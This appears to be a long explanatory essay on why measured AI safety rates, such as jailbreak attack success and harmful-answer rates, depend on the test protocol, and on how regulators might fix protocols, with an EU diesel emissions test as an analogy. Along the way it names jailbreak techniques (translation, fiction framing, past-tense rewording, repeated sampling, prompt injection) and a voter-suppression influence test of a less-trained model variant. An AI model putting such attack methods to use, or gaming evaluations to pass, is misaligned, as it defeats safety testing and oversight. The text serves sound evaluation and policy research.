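# Writing regulatory safety thresholds for AI when measured rates depend on the test procedure

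## How a safety score is produced and how a rule uses it

A safety threshold for an AI model is the score at which some consequence follows, either by law or because the developer has promised it. The models at issue are mostly large language models, programs that answer requests in text and increasingly carry out tasks with software tools. Before release, developers and government testers send them many requests and count how often the answers are harmful. China has a national standard that sets such thresholds, the Standardization Administration of China's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2025), which took effect in November 2025. According to a summary by Tech Jacks Solutions, the tester draws 300 questions that a model ought to refuse, and the model must refuse at least 95 per cent of them. It may refuse at most 5 per cent of 300 legitimate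 questions, so a model that refuses everything would fail.

Percentages like these are measured rates, meaning the share of test cases in which a model shows a specified behaviour under a stated protocol. The protocol is the full set of choices testers make to produce that figure. These choices include the test items, the prompt format, the way the tester queries the model and the scoring of its outputs, according to *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026). That guide comes from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose ten members include the United States, the United Kingdom and the European Union. NIST, the US standards agency, wrote in its January 2026 call for comments, *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, that consistent evaluation practices were only beginning to emerge.

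### From one request to a percentage

*Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of what an attacker might want from a model: help building a phishing website, which imitates a real site to steal passwords. Such a request affects the safety score only if someone includes it in the set of requests used for the test. Public sets are small, typically 100 to 500 harmful requests according to *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness* (Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues, 2025). They are also uneven in quality. Chouldechova and colleagues reviewed the ten requests on political activities in one published set and found only one that would clearly break OpenAI's policy if a model complied.

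The tester then chooses the wording, and can send the phishing request as it stands, translate it into Zulu, or put it inside a science-fiction story. Testers call a rewriting meant to get past a model's safeguards a jailbreak, and they call the measured rate of harmful answers to such requests the attack success rate.

The score also depends on the test settings. Temperature controls how random the choice of each word is. The system prompt is a standing instruction that the operator places before the user's input, and it can affect the score considerably. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model Claude Fable 5.1 reports tests in sixteen policy areas and seven languages. The model gave harmless answers to 94.67 per cent of harmful requests without a system prompt, and to 99.53 per cent with the prompt that the company uses on its consumer site. The failure rates are therefore 5.33 and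 0.47 per cent, so the same model would exceed a 5 per cent limit in the first test but not in the second.

Because a model's replies vary by chance, the tester must also decide how many times to send the request. If the test requires the model to take actions as well as reply, the request runs inside a harness, which is software that gives the model tools, memory and a budget and runs it in a loop. In one of Anthropic's tests of resistance to cyber misuse, a second model plays the attacker. The attacker can call the target model up to 400 times, is told when the target's safeguards have blocked it, and can rewind the conversation to try another approach.

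Suppose the model now replies to the phishing request with a warning, some general advice on web design and a half-usable page template. Whether that counts as harmful depends on the judge, the person or model that labels each answer. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, compared three. The crudest counts any answer as a success for the attacker if it contains none of a list of refusal phrases. Another is a trained classifier with a cut-off at 0.5. For the third they gave a language model a judge prompt, that is, written instructions for scoring, under which it rates how specific (s) and how convincing (c) the answer is, each from 1 to 5. The published scoring method combines these as

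z = (1 − r)(s + c − 2)/8,

where r is 1 for a refusal and 0 otherwise, and a z above 0.5 counts as harmful. An answer rated 3 and 3 comes out at exactly 0.5 and passes as safe; one rated 3 and 4 comes out at 0.625 and does not. Other researchers draw the line elsewhere. In *ReSI* (2026) a model grades answers on a five-point scale and only a 5 counts as a successful attack. Anthropic grades strictly on purpose, and flagged many answers that discouraged drug use because of the procedural detail in them. Even the phrasing of the judge prompt has an effect: *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?* (2026) found that twelve versions of it put one model's harmful rate anywhere from 13.3 to 37.5 per cent.

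The aggregation rule comes last. Suppose the tester sent the phishing request five times, and the judge labelled one reply harmful and the other four harmless. The request contributes 20 per cent if the rule takes the mean over attempts, 100 per cent if it counts only the worst reply, and 0 per cent if it takes a majority vote.

One can write the whole procedure as a function of two things, the model M and the protocol P:

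R(M, P) = (1/n) Σᵢ A[ J(qᵢ, yᵢ₁), …, J(qᵢ, yᵢₖ) ].

Here qᵢ is the i-th of n requests, yᵢⱼ is the model's reply to it on the j-th of k attempts, J is the judge's label (1 for harmful, 0 for harmless) and A is the aggregation rule. The wording, settings and harness affect the score through y. The phrase "the model's harmful-response rate" refers to R but specifies only M, so it does not determine a number. Chouldechova and colleagues liken the rate to survival rates in medicine, where nobody would compare two-year survival on a new drug with three-year survival on the old one. They found that researchers make much the same kind of comparison with attack success rates. In one published comparison, one method scored 89 per cent and its rival 31 per cent, but the first had 392 replies per request to choose from and the second had one.

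### Repeated attempts

The number of attempts deserves separate treatment, because its effect is large and partly calculable. Let p be the chance that a single attempt at a given request produces a harmful answer. If the attempts are independent and p stays fixed, the chance that all k of them fail is (1 − p)ᵏ, and the chance of at least one success is

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ.

If each independent attempt has a 1 per cent chance of success, the chance of at least one success is about 10 per cent over ten attempts and about 63 per cent over a hundred, even though the model is unchanged. Nguyen and colleagues saw a similar effect when they tested Llama 2, an older open model, on 50 plainly worded harmful requests. In their baseline run, the judge that followed written instructions found no successes. When they drew 100 replies to each request, the same judge found a success for half of the requests.

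The formula extends from one request to a whole test set only if every request is equally hard, which is generally false. For example, two models could both score 1 per cent at one attempt on a set of 100 requests. If the first has a 1 per cent chance of failing on each request, its expected score at 100 attempts is 63 per cent. If the second always fails on one request and never on the other 99, its score stays at 1 per cent however many attempts are made. Real models lie somewhere between the two. As long as the attempts are independent, the formula gives an upper bound, because uneven difficulty can only slow the rise in the score.

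In two published results, attackers' success rates rose more slowly over repeated attempts than they would have if every attempt had the same independent chance of success. Anthropic reports that attackers using prompt injection, which hides instructions in material an AI agent will process, succeeded against the earlier model Claude Fable 5 0.6 per cent of the time with one attempt and 6.5 per cent with fifteen. Independent attempts would have given 8.6 per cent. The gap was much wider for Claude Opus 4.6 operating a graphical interface without safeguards. VentureBeat gives a success rate of 17.8 per cent for one attempt and 78.6 per cent by the 200th, a level that independent attempts would have reached by the eighth.

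*Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (Feng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) deals with the problem by treating each request's p as a draw from a Beta distribution, a flexible family of distributions between 0 and 1. On that assumption, the share of requests for which all N attempts fail shrinks roughly in proportion to N^(−α), where α reflects how many requests have a chance of success close to zero. If α is 0.4 and all of the first 100 attempts fail for half the requests, all of the first 1,000 will fail for about a fifth. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) had explained the same slow rise in success rates for ordinary problem-solving. The chance of failing every attempt falls exponentially for each problem, but very hard problems slow the fall in the average. With 100 attempts per request, Feng and colleagues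 predicted the success rate at 1,000 to within 1.66 percentage points on average, against 12.04 for a simpler baseline. They also found that the ranking of attacks can change with the number of attempts. One attack on GPT-4.1-mini did worse than another at a single attempt but better at fifteen. A rule-maker therefore cannot convert a limit at one attempt into a limit at a hundred without knowing how difficulty varies across the requests.

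If one harmful label is enough to count a request as a failure, every extra attempt also gives the judge another chance to be wrong, as Beyer and colleagues point out. A judge that wrongly flags 1 per cent of harmless answers, with independent errors, will count 63 per cent of requests as failures when each is tried a hundred times, even if every answer is harmless.

### What follows from a score

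Crossing some thresholds only brings a model under a rule. Training compute, the amount of calculation used to build the model, is a natural candidate for this kind of threshold because outsiders can verify it and it is known before anyone has run a safety test. *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (Schuett, Choi and colleagues, 2025) found wide agreement among 166 experts that compute alone should not determine whether a risk is unacceptable.

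Other thresholds trigger extra safeguards. Anthropic defines two such thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A CB-1 model could meaningfully help someone with basic technical training make a known weapon, and a CB-2 model could substitute for the rare experts needed to develop a new one. Anthropic placed its September 2026 model at CB-1, with some uncertainty, and released the general version with biological safeguards.

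A threshold can also bar release. The "red lines" in the survey by Schuett and colleagues are close to this, since they mark capabilities that are unacceptable whatever the mitigations. A maximum failure rate has the same effect if a regulator makes it a condition of going to market. A rough test protocol may be enough for deciding which models deserve a closer look, where a mistake leads to some extra scrutiny. A rough protocol is much harder to defend when its result keeps a product off the market or lets a dangerous one on. Nearly a third of the experts surveyed neither agreed nor disagreed that thresholds should be quantitative.

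Safety scores also differ in what they measure. A capability score measures how well a model can do a dangerous task, while a safeguard-failure rate measures how often a model with its protections in place gives harmful help. The same model can be high on one and low on the other. To test whether its model could run a covert influence campaign, Anthropic placed a "helpful-only" variant, one with reduced harmlessness training, in a harness that simulates several social media platforms. In a voter-suppression scenario, the variant's median score was 29.5 out of 32, while the fully trained model refused the task. The variant's score was in the range that Anthropic associates with its upper threshold for manipulation, but the company called the result inconclusive because the test had hit its ceiling and the people being persuaded were simulated.

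Capability and safeguard scores need different test protocols, though a half-hearted test of either kind makes the model look safer than it is. In a capability test, the tester tries to avoid refusals, which can look like inability, and has to work to get the model's best performance by, for example, tuning prompts and raising the reasoning effort. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science accepts that prompts may then differ from model to model, though the scoring should not. In a safeguard test, the model should have the same protections that users will encounter, and the tester's effort goes into attacking them.

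### False passes and false fails

A model gets a false pass when it passes the test but its true value is on the wrong side of the threshold, and a false fail when it fails but its true value is within the limit. The true value is what the same protocol would yield with unlimited test cases and a judge that made no errors. Deciding whether that protocol is the right one is a separate and often harder problem.

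Chance alone produces both errors. Suppose a test of 300 independent questions tolerates 15 failures, or 5 per cent. A model whose true failure rate is 6 per cent will still pass about 28 per cent of the time, and one whose true rate is 4 per cent will fail about 15 per cent of the time. More questions would help with that, but they would not help with a faulty judge. Chouldechova and colleagues write the expected measured rate as

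TPR × a + FPR × (1 − a),

where a is the true rate, TPR is the share of harmful answers that the judge catches and FPR is the share of harmless answers that it wrongly flags. In their example two systems both have a true rate of 50 per cent, and the judge labels 80 per cent of each system's answers correctly. But its mistakes fall differently on the two, and the expected measured rates are 46 and 60 per cent. With a limit of 55 per cent, one of these equally safe systems fails falsely. With a limit of 48, the other passes falsely.

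False alarms distort the measured rate most when harm is rare, and a regulator would presumably want to set a limit at a low rate. Suppose 1 per cent of answers are harmful, and the judge flags 90 per cent of those and 2 per cent of the harmless ones. The measured rate is then about 2.9 per cent, and about two-thirds of the flagged answers are harmless. The decision rule is the stated way of turning an uncertain score into a pass or a fail, and it determines whether to risk wrongly passing or wrongly failing a system whose score lies near the limit.

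There are five main views on how rules for frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models, should handle scores that depend on the test procedure. The first is to write a single procedure into the rule, so that every model takes the same test and the percentage always means the same thing. The second, which the EU's Code of Practice leans towards, is to let developers set their own criteria but require them to justify their choices. The third, familiar from drug trials, is for the parties to fix the question and the analysis before anyone sees the results. The fourth is to base the limit on the strongest realistic test, because a determined attacker will not stop at a mild one. The fifth is to have the regulator keep control of the test, so that developers cannot tune a model to it.

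## How far scores move when only the test procedure changes

All five views respond to the same kind of experiment, in which researchers keep the model fixed, change one part of the test procedure and measure how the score changes. Xinran Zhang's *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?* is the simplest example. Zhang gave six models the 400 harmful requests in HarmBench, a public test set, and kept one answer per request from each model. Claude Sonnet 4.6, one of the six, then judged all the answers under twelve different judge prompts. Because the answers and the judge stayed the same, only the judge prompt could change the score.

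### Rewording the judge's instructions

All twelve prompts defined harm as specific, actionable information that would enable the requested behaviour. Zhang varied the task (check an answer claim by claim or give a single overall verdict) and the framing (cast the judge as an expert or simply state the task). For each of the four combinations, Zhang wrote three versions that differed only in phrasing.

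DeepSeek V3 had the largest swing, 24.2 percentage points between its lowest and highest harmful rates. The average swing over the six models was 13.4 points. Most of this came from phrasing rather than from the deliberate differences in task and framing. Among prompts with the same task and framing that differed only in wording, the largest swing for each model averaged 10.8 points. One prompt for the judge read "Evaluate AI model responses for harmful content using claim-level decomposition", and another read "Decompose and evaluate AI responses for harmful content at the claim level". DeepSeek V3's harmful rate was 21.1 per cent under the first and 35.1 per cent under the second.

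A rule could cap the harmful rate at 20 per cent and let the tester choose the judge prompt. The table shows how many of the twelve prompt wordings in Zhang's results would let each model pass at that limit and at three others.

| Model | Lowest and highest rate (%) | 5% limit | 10% limit | 20% limit | 30% limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3 | 13.3–37.5 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 7 |
| GLM-5 | 7.9–26.6 | 0 | 2 | 8 | 12 |
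| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 4.8–21.9 | 1 | 3 | 10 | 12 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 3.9–17.7 | 2 | 6 | 12 | 12 |
| GPT-4.1 | 3.2–5.2 | 8 | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| MiniMax M2 | 0.0–4.2 | 12 | 12 | 12 | 12 |

With a limit of 20 per cent, three of the six models pass or fail depending on the wording. Moving the limit just changes which models are affected. GPT-4.1's score varies by only about two points across wordings, but a 5 per cent limit falls within that range, and the model fails under four wordings.

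Li, Fan and Zhuang (2026), in *SafetyRepro*, offer a way to express this as a single number. If a model passes under a share p of n procedures, the chance that two different procedures picked at random give opposite verdicts is

2n p(1 − p)/(n − 1).

For GLM-5, 8 of Zhang's 12 wordings give a rate on one side of the 20 per cent limit and 4 on the other. Two laboratories that each picked a different wording in good faith would contradict each other 48 per cent of the time. The figure is 41 per cent for DeepSeek V3 and 30 per cent for Claude Sonnet 4.6.

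GLM-5's four failures at 20 per cent all occur under the third version of each combination, as do GPT-4.1's four failures at 5 per cent, so the failures don't look like random noise. For some reason the judge was harsher under those phrasings. A developer who noticed the pattern could avoid those phrasings.

The ranking of the models varied much less than the rates. Zhang measured agreement between rankings with Kendall's τ, which is 1 when two rankings order every pair of models alike and −1 when they order every pair oppositely. The mean was 0.89, which means that two wordings disagreed, on average, about the order of slightly less than one of the fifteen pairs that six models form. DeepSeek V3 had the highest harmful rate under all twelve wordings, and MiniMax M2 had the lowest or tied for it. The reversals were among models with similar scores, such as GLM-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. This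 stability helps in judging which of two very different models is safer. It helps much less with a limit, because a harsher wording can raise every model's score and turn passes into fails without changing the order.

More importantly, the swings were very uneven across types of request. For copyright, where it is often debatable whether a paraphrase does any harm, the measured rate moved by 39.6 points. Copyright requests make up a quarter of HarmBench, so that alone could shift the overall score by about ten points. The swing was only 4.3 points for chemical and biological requests, and zero for harassment. A regulator concerned with weapons would presumably leave copyright out of the test, and would then face a much smaller problem in absolute terms. But the mean harmful rate for chemical and biological requests was 5.5 per cent, so a swing of 4.3 points is still large relative to any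 limit a regulator would want to set.

Zhang had no human labels to compare the verdicts with, so the experiment cannot show which of the twelve wordings is right. The judge may be catching harm under the harsh wordings that it misses under the others. The experiment also covers only one test set, one main judge and one answer per request. It shows that "harmful rate on HarmBench, as judged by Claude Sonnet 4.6" is an incomplete description, but not that the test is inaccurate.

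*Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* (Weng, Feng and Xie, 2026) provides some evidence that better judge models give steadier verdicts. The researchers gave judges records of AI agents' actions and a written safety policy, then rewrote the policy in ways that three annotators certified kept its meaning. They subtracted the background rate at which a judge contradicts itself on an identical prompt. With four small, cheap judge models, equivalent rewrites changed up to 9.1 per cent of verdicts beyond this background rate. For three of the four, moving the exceptions into their own section at the front was the most disruptive change. GPT-5.6-sol, a frontier model, showed no excess. Even so, 31 per cent of the changes in its verdicts were on clear-cut cases under rewrites that should have made no difference.

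That is a small effect, and it suggests that some of what Zhang found is specific to particular judges. But the two experiments do not measure quite the same thing. Changes of verdict in opposite directions can cancel out in an average, whereas Zhang's third versions consistently pushed rates upwards. *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) reports that rephrasing a judge's instructions produces more variance than there is among human annotators. Averaging over several phrasings is another remedy. Selective averaging recovered 86 per cent of the robustness of full averaging, with about twice the computation of a single prompt instead of five times.

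A consistent judge can still apply the wrong standard. When Weng and colleagues replaced a strict policy with a lenient one, the judges changed between 32 and 71 per cent of their verdicts, nearly all in the expected direction, so they were evidently using the policy. By contrast, *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not* (Alloula, Licini and colleagues, 2026) reports that the thirteen judges it tested rarely revised an evaluation when the definition of safety differed from the one they had learned in training. Perhaps judges can tighten or relax a familiar standard more easily than they can adopt an unfamiliar one. If so, a legislature that writes its own definition of harm into a judge prompt should check that the judge uses it.

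### Replacing the judge

Replacing the whole scoring method is a bigger change than rewording the judge prompt. In *Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments*, Khan and Hadfield-Menell (2026) split each of five safety benchmarks into its requests and its scorer (the judge model, its instructions and its scale). They ran every set of requests with every scorer on thirteen open models. Each model answered each request once, and all five scorers labelled that answer.

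Five scorers judged the same answers to requests from one benchmark, ForbiddenQuestions. The benchmark's own scorer labelled 97 per cent of the answers unsafe, while the other four labelled about 45, 35, 29 and 12 per cent unsafe. The ForbiddenQuestions scorer in effect counts any answer as unsafe, whereas the most lenient scorer, from JailbreakBench, counts only answers that contain specific harmful details. A limit of 20 per cent unsafe would therefore mean very different things under these two scorers.

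Khan and Hadfield-Menell found that scores varied more when they swapped scorers than requests, even after they excluded the ForbiddenQuestions scorer as too blunt. The median standard deviation was 15.5 points for scorers and 9.9 for requests. The pattern held for eight of the thirteen models, and they call the comparison suggestive because their sample is small. As in Zhang's experiment, the ranking was stable at the top and bottom but not in the middle. One model fine-tuned for finance moved across nine places.

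The JailbreakBench scorer, with its strict and explicit criterion, was the most stable when the requests changed. The benchmarks' model rankings agreed well for fraud and adult content but poorly for privacy, political campaigning and hate. Together with Zhang's contrast between weapons and copyright, this suggests that scores depend less on the scorer when the harm is more concrete.

*When Scanners Lie* (Erez, Hofman and colleagues, 2026) examined Garak, an open-source scanner that companies use to test models. Garak sends standard attacks to a model and reports how often they succeed, mostly by matching keywords and text patterns. The researchers ran 25 categories of attack against three models and labelled the answers with both Garak's own evaluators and a language model judge. The two methods disagreed on more than 5 per cent of answers in 22 categories, and on more than half in six.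 Disagreement ranged from 1.3 to 97 per cent across categories. The researchers estimate that reported success rates can vary by up to 33 points either way, depending on the evaluator.

Much of this is a case against keyword matching, which few would now defend for a legal test. Garak's evaluators agreed with a third model, used as the reference, 72 per cent of the time, and the language-model judge agreed with it 89 per cent of the time. The reference model agreed with human labels on 93 per cent of a sample of 200, though one of the researchers supplied those labels. More surprisingly, Garak's crude evaluators did better than the judge in four categories, and a majority vote among three language-model judges did slightly worse than the best of the three alone.

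The evidence suggests that judges differ in more than severity, and that a regulator therefore can't use a fixed formula to convert one judge's scores into another's. *Judge-dependent safety gains and model-specific helpfulness costs of evidence-sufficiency prompting* (2026) concerns a technique for making medical chatbots less overconfident. Two judges from different companies labelled the same 3,534 answers and agreed on 67 per cent. The main judge labelled 1,147 answers unsafe that the second labelled safe, and the reverse happened 15 times. Both found that the technique helped, but one put the improvement at 24.7 points and the other at 13.1. If the judges differed only in severity, the gap between them would have been about the same for every model, but it was 54 points for Gemini 3.5 Flash and under 5 for Grok 4.3.

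Judges sometimes agree more closely than this. In *Single Canonical Prompts Underestimate LLM Safety's Surface-Form Sensitivity*, Zhou, Yao and colleagues (2026) used a judge to decide whether each answer gave operationally useful help with a harmful request, and had a second company's model check 250 of the verdicts. The two agreed on 95.2 per cent of them, with the original judge flagging 21 answers and the second model 19. The original judge also agreed closely with a human annotator, in both Chinese and English.

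Judges' mistakes can change which attack looks most dangerous. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) corrected attack success rates for the share of flagged answers that were truly harmful. In one comparison, the attack with the highest reported rate, which works by drawing many samples, had the lowest rate after the correction. The paper proposes collecting several flagged answers per request before counting the attack as a success.

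### Changing the requests, the answer format and the settings

Zhou and colleagues designed their experiment mainly to vary the requests. They took 370 harmful requests and prepared four other forms of each: a paraphrase, a Chinese translation, a mixture of the two languages, and an indirect or hypothetical version. They gave all five forms to five models, with randomness set to zero.

On average, scores changed very little. Of twenty comparisons between a new form and the original, only six were statistically significant, and in most of those the model behaved more safely. When the researchers sent the original wording five times to two of the models, the replies were often worded differently, but no reply to any of the 370 requests changed from safe to unsafe.

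The average hides a good deal of movement, though, because different requests fail in different forms. Gemini 2.5 Pro's unsafe rate was 14.9 per cent on the original wording and between 6.5 and 14.3 per cent on the other four, so it would pass a 20 per cent limit whichever form the tester chose. But it gave an unsafe answer to at least one form of 27.8 per cent of the requests, so it would fail the same limit if a failure on any form counted. Across the five models, the rate counted this way was between 3.3 and 12.9 percentage points higher than the rate for the worst single form. Three of the four new forms relied on the same Chinese translation software, so these figures may not carry over to other rewordings.

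The format of the answer can matter more than the wording of the request. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026) tested the February 2026 versions of six leading models in 60,112 scored evaluations, with preregistered main hypotheses and analyses. A follow-up on five models presented the same items as either multiple-choice or open questions. The open format raised measured resistance to sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear, by 19.6 points. It raised scores on a social bias test by 4.8 points and lowered them on a general-knowledge test, used as a control, by 9.2 points. A program scored the multiple-choice answers and a model judged the open ones, so the gaps reflect the whole procedure and are weak evidence about the models' underlying safety.

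The best-documented small effect in this literature comes from Gringras's main experiment. Two of its three harnesses changed the pooled safety score by less than two points, the equivalence margin set in advance. The third, which splits each question into parts, lowered the score by 7.3 points. Splitting the questions dropped the multiple-choice options, which accidentally changed the test format. Pooled scores can also hide opposite effects on different models. On the sycophancy items, the third harness lowered Claude Opus 4.6's score by 16.8 points and raised Llama 4's by 18.8. Scoring refusals with a keyword-based detector would have created, reversed or overstated four of five exploratory findings.

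*Flaw or Artifact?* (2025) tested seven models with twelve prompt templates on six benchmarks and found that much of the reported sensitivity to wording came from rigid scoring, which marks a correct answer wrong if it is phrased unexpectedly. When a model judged the answers instead, scores varied much less across templates and rankings agreed more. Rewording a request therefore seems to have only a modest effect on an average score if the scoring is competent, which makes scoring a more serious problem than wording.

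Li and colleagues varied several settings together, and their results are the most alarming of all, though for the least representative models. They took three open models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, compressed to run on consumer hardware, and five benchmarks related to bias, truthfulness and refusal. For each benchmark they tried up to 48 combinations of prompt template, randomness, number of worked examples and method of reading the answer. The question was how often the comparison between two models reverses. If model A scores higher than B in N₊ of the combinations C, and lower in N₋, their measure is

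ρ = min(N₊, N₋)/|C|.

ρ is zero if no two combinations of settings contradict each other outright, and it cannot exceed one half. For one pair of models on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, ρ was 0.479, so the choice of settings made the comparison nearly a coin toss. On XSTest, which checks whether models refuse harmless requests, the tester could obtain any of the six possible rankings of the three models by choosing the settings.

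Li and colleagues note that the sixth ranking on XSTest disappears if the tester may not use the highest level of randomness. More significantly, some of the combinations measure different things. One method is based on the text the model writes, and the other compares the probabilities it assigns to the listed options. When they kept only the second method, all twelve remaining combinations on TruthfulQA produced the same ranking. On ToxiGen, a test of implicit hate speech, ρ stayed as high as 0.417. Fixing one setting can therefore make rankings agree completely on one benchmark but have almost no effect on another.

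Scores can also differ when the stated settings are the same. Li and colleagues ran one model through three popular evaluation packages, including the UK AI Security Institute's, with the same stated configuration. The scores differed by up to 21.7 points on TruthfulQA and 22.7 on the bias test, because each package scored a somewhat different thing. Gringras's earlier post, *I Used Safety Benchmarks to Test Agentic Scaffolding*, describes a similar problem among government testers. In late 2024, the American, British and Singaporean institutes gave one model the same mathematics test and got different results. They compared notes and traced the discrepancy to how their software extracted answers and to limits on the length of replies.

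### Changing how the labels are combined

Testers who agree on everything up to this point, including the label on every answer, can still disagree about which system is safer. In *Do AI-for-Science Agents Preserve Model Safety?*, Lee, Sriram and Erichson (2026) put 50 harmful chemistry requests to several models, with and without harnesses designed for scientific work, and sampled three answers to each request. In one comparison, they phrased the requests in the past tense, a known way of weakening refusals, and tested GPT-5.6-Luna alone and inside a harness called STELLA.

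The harness made the model safer as measured by the mean over all answers, but less safe as measured by the share of requests with at least one harmful answer in three. With the harness, 34 of 150 answers were harmful (22.7 per cent), spread over 20 of the 50 requests (40 per cent). Without it, 40 answers were harmful (26.7 per cent), but they were concentrated on 18 requests (36 per cent). A limit of 25 per cent on the mean would therefore pass the model with the harness and fail it without, while a limit of 38 per cent on the share of requests would do the opposite.

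These differences are too small to support any conclusion about STELLA. The systems differ by two requests on one measure and by four points on the other, which is about the standard error for the harness. The case does show that the aggregation rule can reverse a verdict when the answers and labels stay the same. Elsewhere in the same experiment, the harness had effects far too large to be noise, including a rise from 2 to 72 per cent for GPT-5.2 in the DrugAgent harness.

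The choice between the two rules depends on which harm the rule-maker fears. If harm accumulates with each bad answer, as with insults or bad medical advice, the mean is the natural measure. If one good recipe for a poison is enough to cause harm, and the person asking can try again, it matters more whether the model ever provides one than how often it does so on average.

### When two scores are comparable

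Score shifts like these limit which safety percentages can be compared, but they don't show that the percentages are worthless or that legal limits on them are misguided. Chouldechova and colleagues set out when two attack success rates are comparable. They distinguish an estimate, which is the number a test produces, from an estimand, which is the quantity the test is supposed to estimate. Defining the estimand for a jailbreak test requires stating what counts as a success, which population of requests is of interest, what the attacker knows and can do, and how to combine individual successes into a score. Two rates are comparable if they meet two conditions. The first, which the paper calls conceptual coherence, is that comparing their estimands bears on the claim at issue. The second, measurement validity, is that each rate accurately measures its estimand.

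Published work often fails the first condition, and Chouldechova and colleagues repeated some of it to see how much this mattered. An earlier team had reported that certain randomness settings made Llama 2 easier to jailbreak. When Chouldechova and colleagues tested 100 requests with 49 replies under each setting, the chance that a single reply was harmful stayed near 20 per cent under almost all settings. Only the chance of getting at least one harmful reply in 49 rose with randomness, so the reported weakness came largely from the aggregation rule. They also sent 160 requests to Llama 2 without any jailbreak, fifty times each at high randomness, and reached a success rate of 83 per cent. The best of seventeen jailbreaks in a published comparison had scored 88 per cent, though with a different judge.

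A legal limit involves a comparison even when it is applied to a single model, because the number may be based on earlier models' scores and every later model must meet it. If a regulator settles on 20 per cent after looking at scores from a lenient judge prompt, and a developer then uses a harsh one, the limit and the developer's score refer to different quantities. The same is true of two developers who each report 15 per cent under their own protocols. The argument therefore succeeds against limits that leave the test procedure open, and Zhang's wordings show how much scores can differ as a result.

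This objection fails against a limit that comes with its own test protocol. Once the rule fixes the requests, the attacker's resources, the judge and its prompt, and how results are aggregated, all the scores estimate the same quantity, so the first condition is met. Chouldechova and colleagues themselves recommend defining the quantity, choosing requests that would really break the stated policy, and reporting the judge's errors separately for each system.

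The second condition is harder to meet through regulation. A protocol can be precise and still measure nothing of interest. Chouldechova and colleagues give the example of a test that counts an answer as unsafe if it contains the word "hibiscus". A fixed judge may also treat models unequally. In Zhang's results, DeepSeek V3's harmful rate is 10 points above GPT-4.1's under one wording and 32 points above it under another. Adopting either wording in a rule would not make the resulting gap correct.

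For this last problem there is at least a partial remedy. Anyone who knows what share of harmful answers (TPR) and of harmless ones (FPR) the judge flags can turn the earlier formula round and recover the true rate a:

a = (measured rate − FPR)/(TPR − FPR).

In the earlier example, two equally safe systems had measured rates of 46 and 60 per cent. The figures imply that the judge flags 76 per cent of harmful answers and 16 per cent of harmless ones from the first system, and 90 and 30 per cent from the second. With those values, the formula returns the true rate of 50 per cent for both. However, the correction needs a separate pair of error rates for every model tested, and estimating them requires human labels on that model's own answers. A protocol that specifies only the judge and its prompt does not provide these error rates.

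## First view: write one test procedure into the rule

If a percentage has a fixed meaning only under a fixed test protocol, one remedy is for the law to specify the protocol. On this view, a legislator who writes "no more than 5 per cent harmful answers" sets a limit only by also specifying the requests, the attempts, the judge and the aggregation rule. If the law omits these, the developer or a laboratory that the developer pays will usually decide how strict the limit is.

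Some models, like GLM-5 in Zhang's experiment, pass under some judge prompts and fail under others. The developer of such a model cannot know before release whether it is legal, and a regulator that acts on the result from one prompt will face a defence that cites the result from another. With a single protocol annexed to the rule, the developer can run the official test during training, fix the problems it finds and predict the result. Courts, competitors and universities can repeat the test and should get nearly the same answer.

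The annexed test need not be the best one available. If every model takes the same test, the legislature can allow for the test's faults when it sets the limit, for example by setting a higher limit because the judge is known to be harsh. This works only if the faults affect all models about equally.

A complete clause might read: "The tester sends each of the 1,000 requests in Annex A five times to the publicly sold version of the model, with its usual system prompt. The judge model in Annex B, following the instructions in Annex C, may label no more than 2 per cent of the answers harmful." This is long for a legal limit, though vehicle emissions law is far longer.

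### How a diesel car passes its test

Before a manufacturer can sell a new type of car in the European Union, a national authority has to approve it based on tests of a representative vehicle. Regulation (EC) No 715/2007 sets the Euro 6 limits, including 80 milligrams of nitrogen oxides (NOx) per kilometre for diesel cars. What that figure means depends on the test, which a separate Commission regulation, (EU) 2017/1151, describes over hundreds of pages.

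Before the test, the car must have covered between 3,000 and 15,000 km, so that the engine is run in. The laboratory fills it with a reference diesel that contains 6 to 7 per cent biodiesel and at most 10 milligrams of sulphur per kilogram. A driver takes the car through the whole test cycle once to bring the engine and exhaust treatment to a known state, and the car then stands for 6 to 36 hours at 23 ± 3 °C. The test therefore begins with a cold engine, when catalysts work badly.

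The car runs on rollers, which have to resist the wheels as much as a real road and the air would. The resisting force at speed v is

F = f₀ + f₁v + f₂v²,

and engineers find the three coefficients by letting the car coast in neutral on a test track and timing how quickly it slows down. These are the road-load settings. If they are too low, the engine has less work to do and the exhaust contains less NOx, so a mistake here has much the same effect as raising the legal limit.

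During the test, a screen shows the driver what speed to hold at each second. For cars of ordinary power, the speed is zero for the first 11 seconds, 5.4 km/h at the 14th and 26.0 km/h at the 19th. The full cycle has 589 seconds of slow driving, 433 of medium, 455 of fast and 323 of very fast, with a peak of 131.3 km/h. The driver must stay within 2 km/h of the prescribed speed, with one second's leeway either way. The regulation allows up to ten departures from that band, each no longer than a second.

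Meanwhile the laboratory dilutes the exhaust with air and collects a constant share of the mixture in bags. In simplified form, the emissions in grams per kilometre are

m = VρkC/(10⁶d).

V is the volume of diluted exhaust in litres, ρ the density the regulation assigns to NOx (2.05 grams per litre), k a correction for humidity, C the NOx concentration in parts per million minus what was already in the air, and d the distance in kilometres. Suppose V is 240,000 litres and k is 1. Over the 23.3 km cycle, a car exactly at the limit emits about 1.86 grams of NOx, which gives a C of about 3.8 parts per million in the bags. If the first test result is no more than 90 per cent of the limit, one test is enough. Otherwise the laboratory repeats the test, up to three tests in all, and the average counts.

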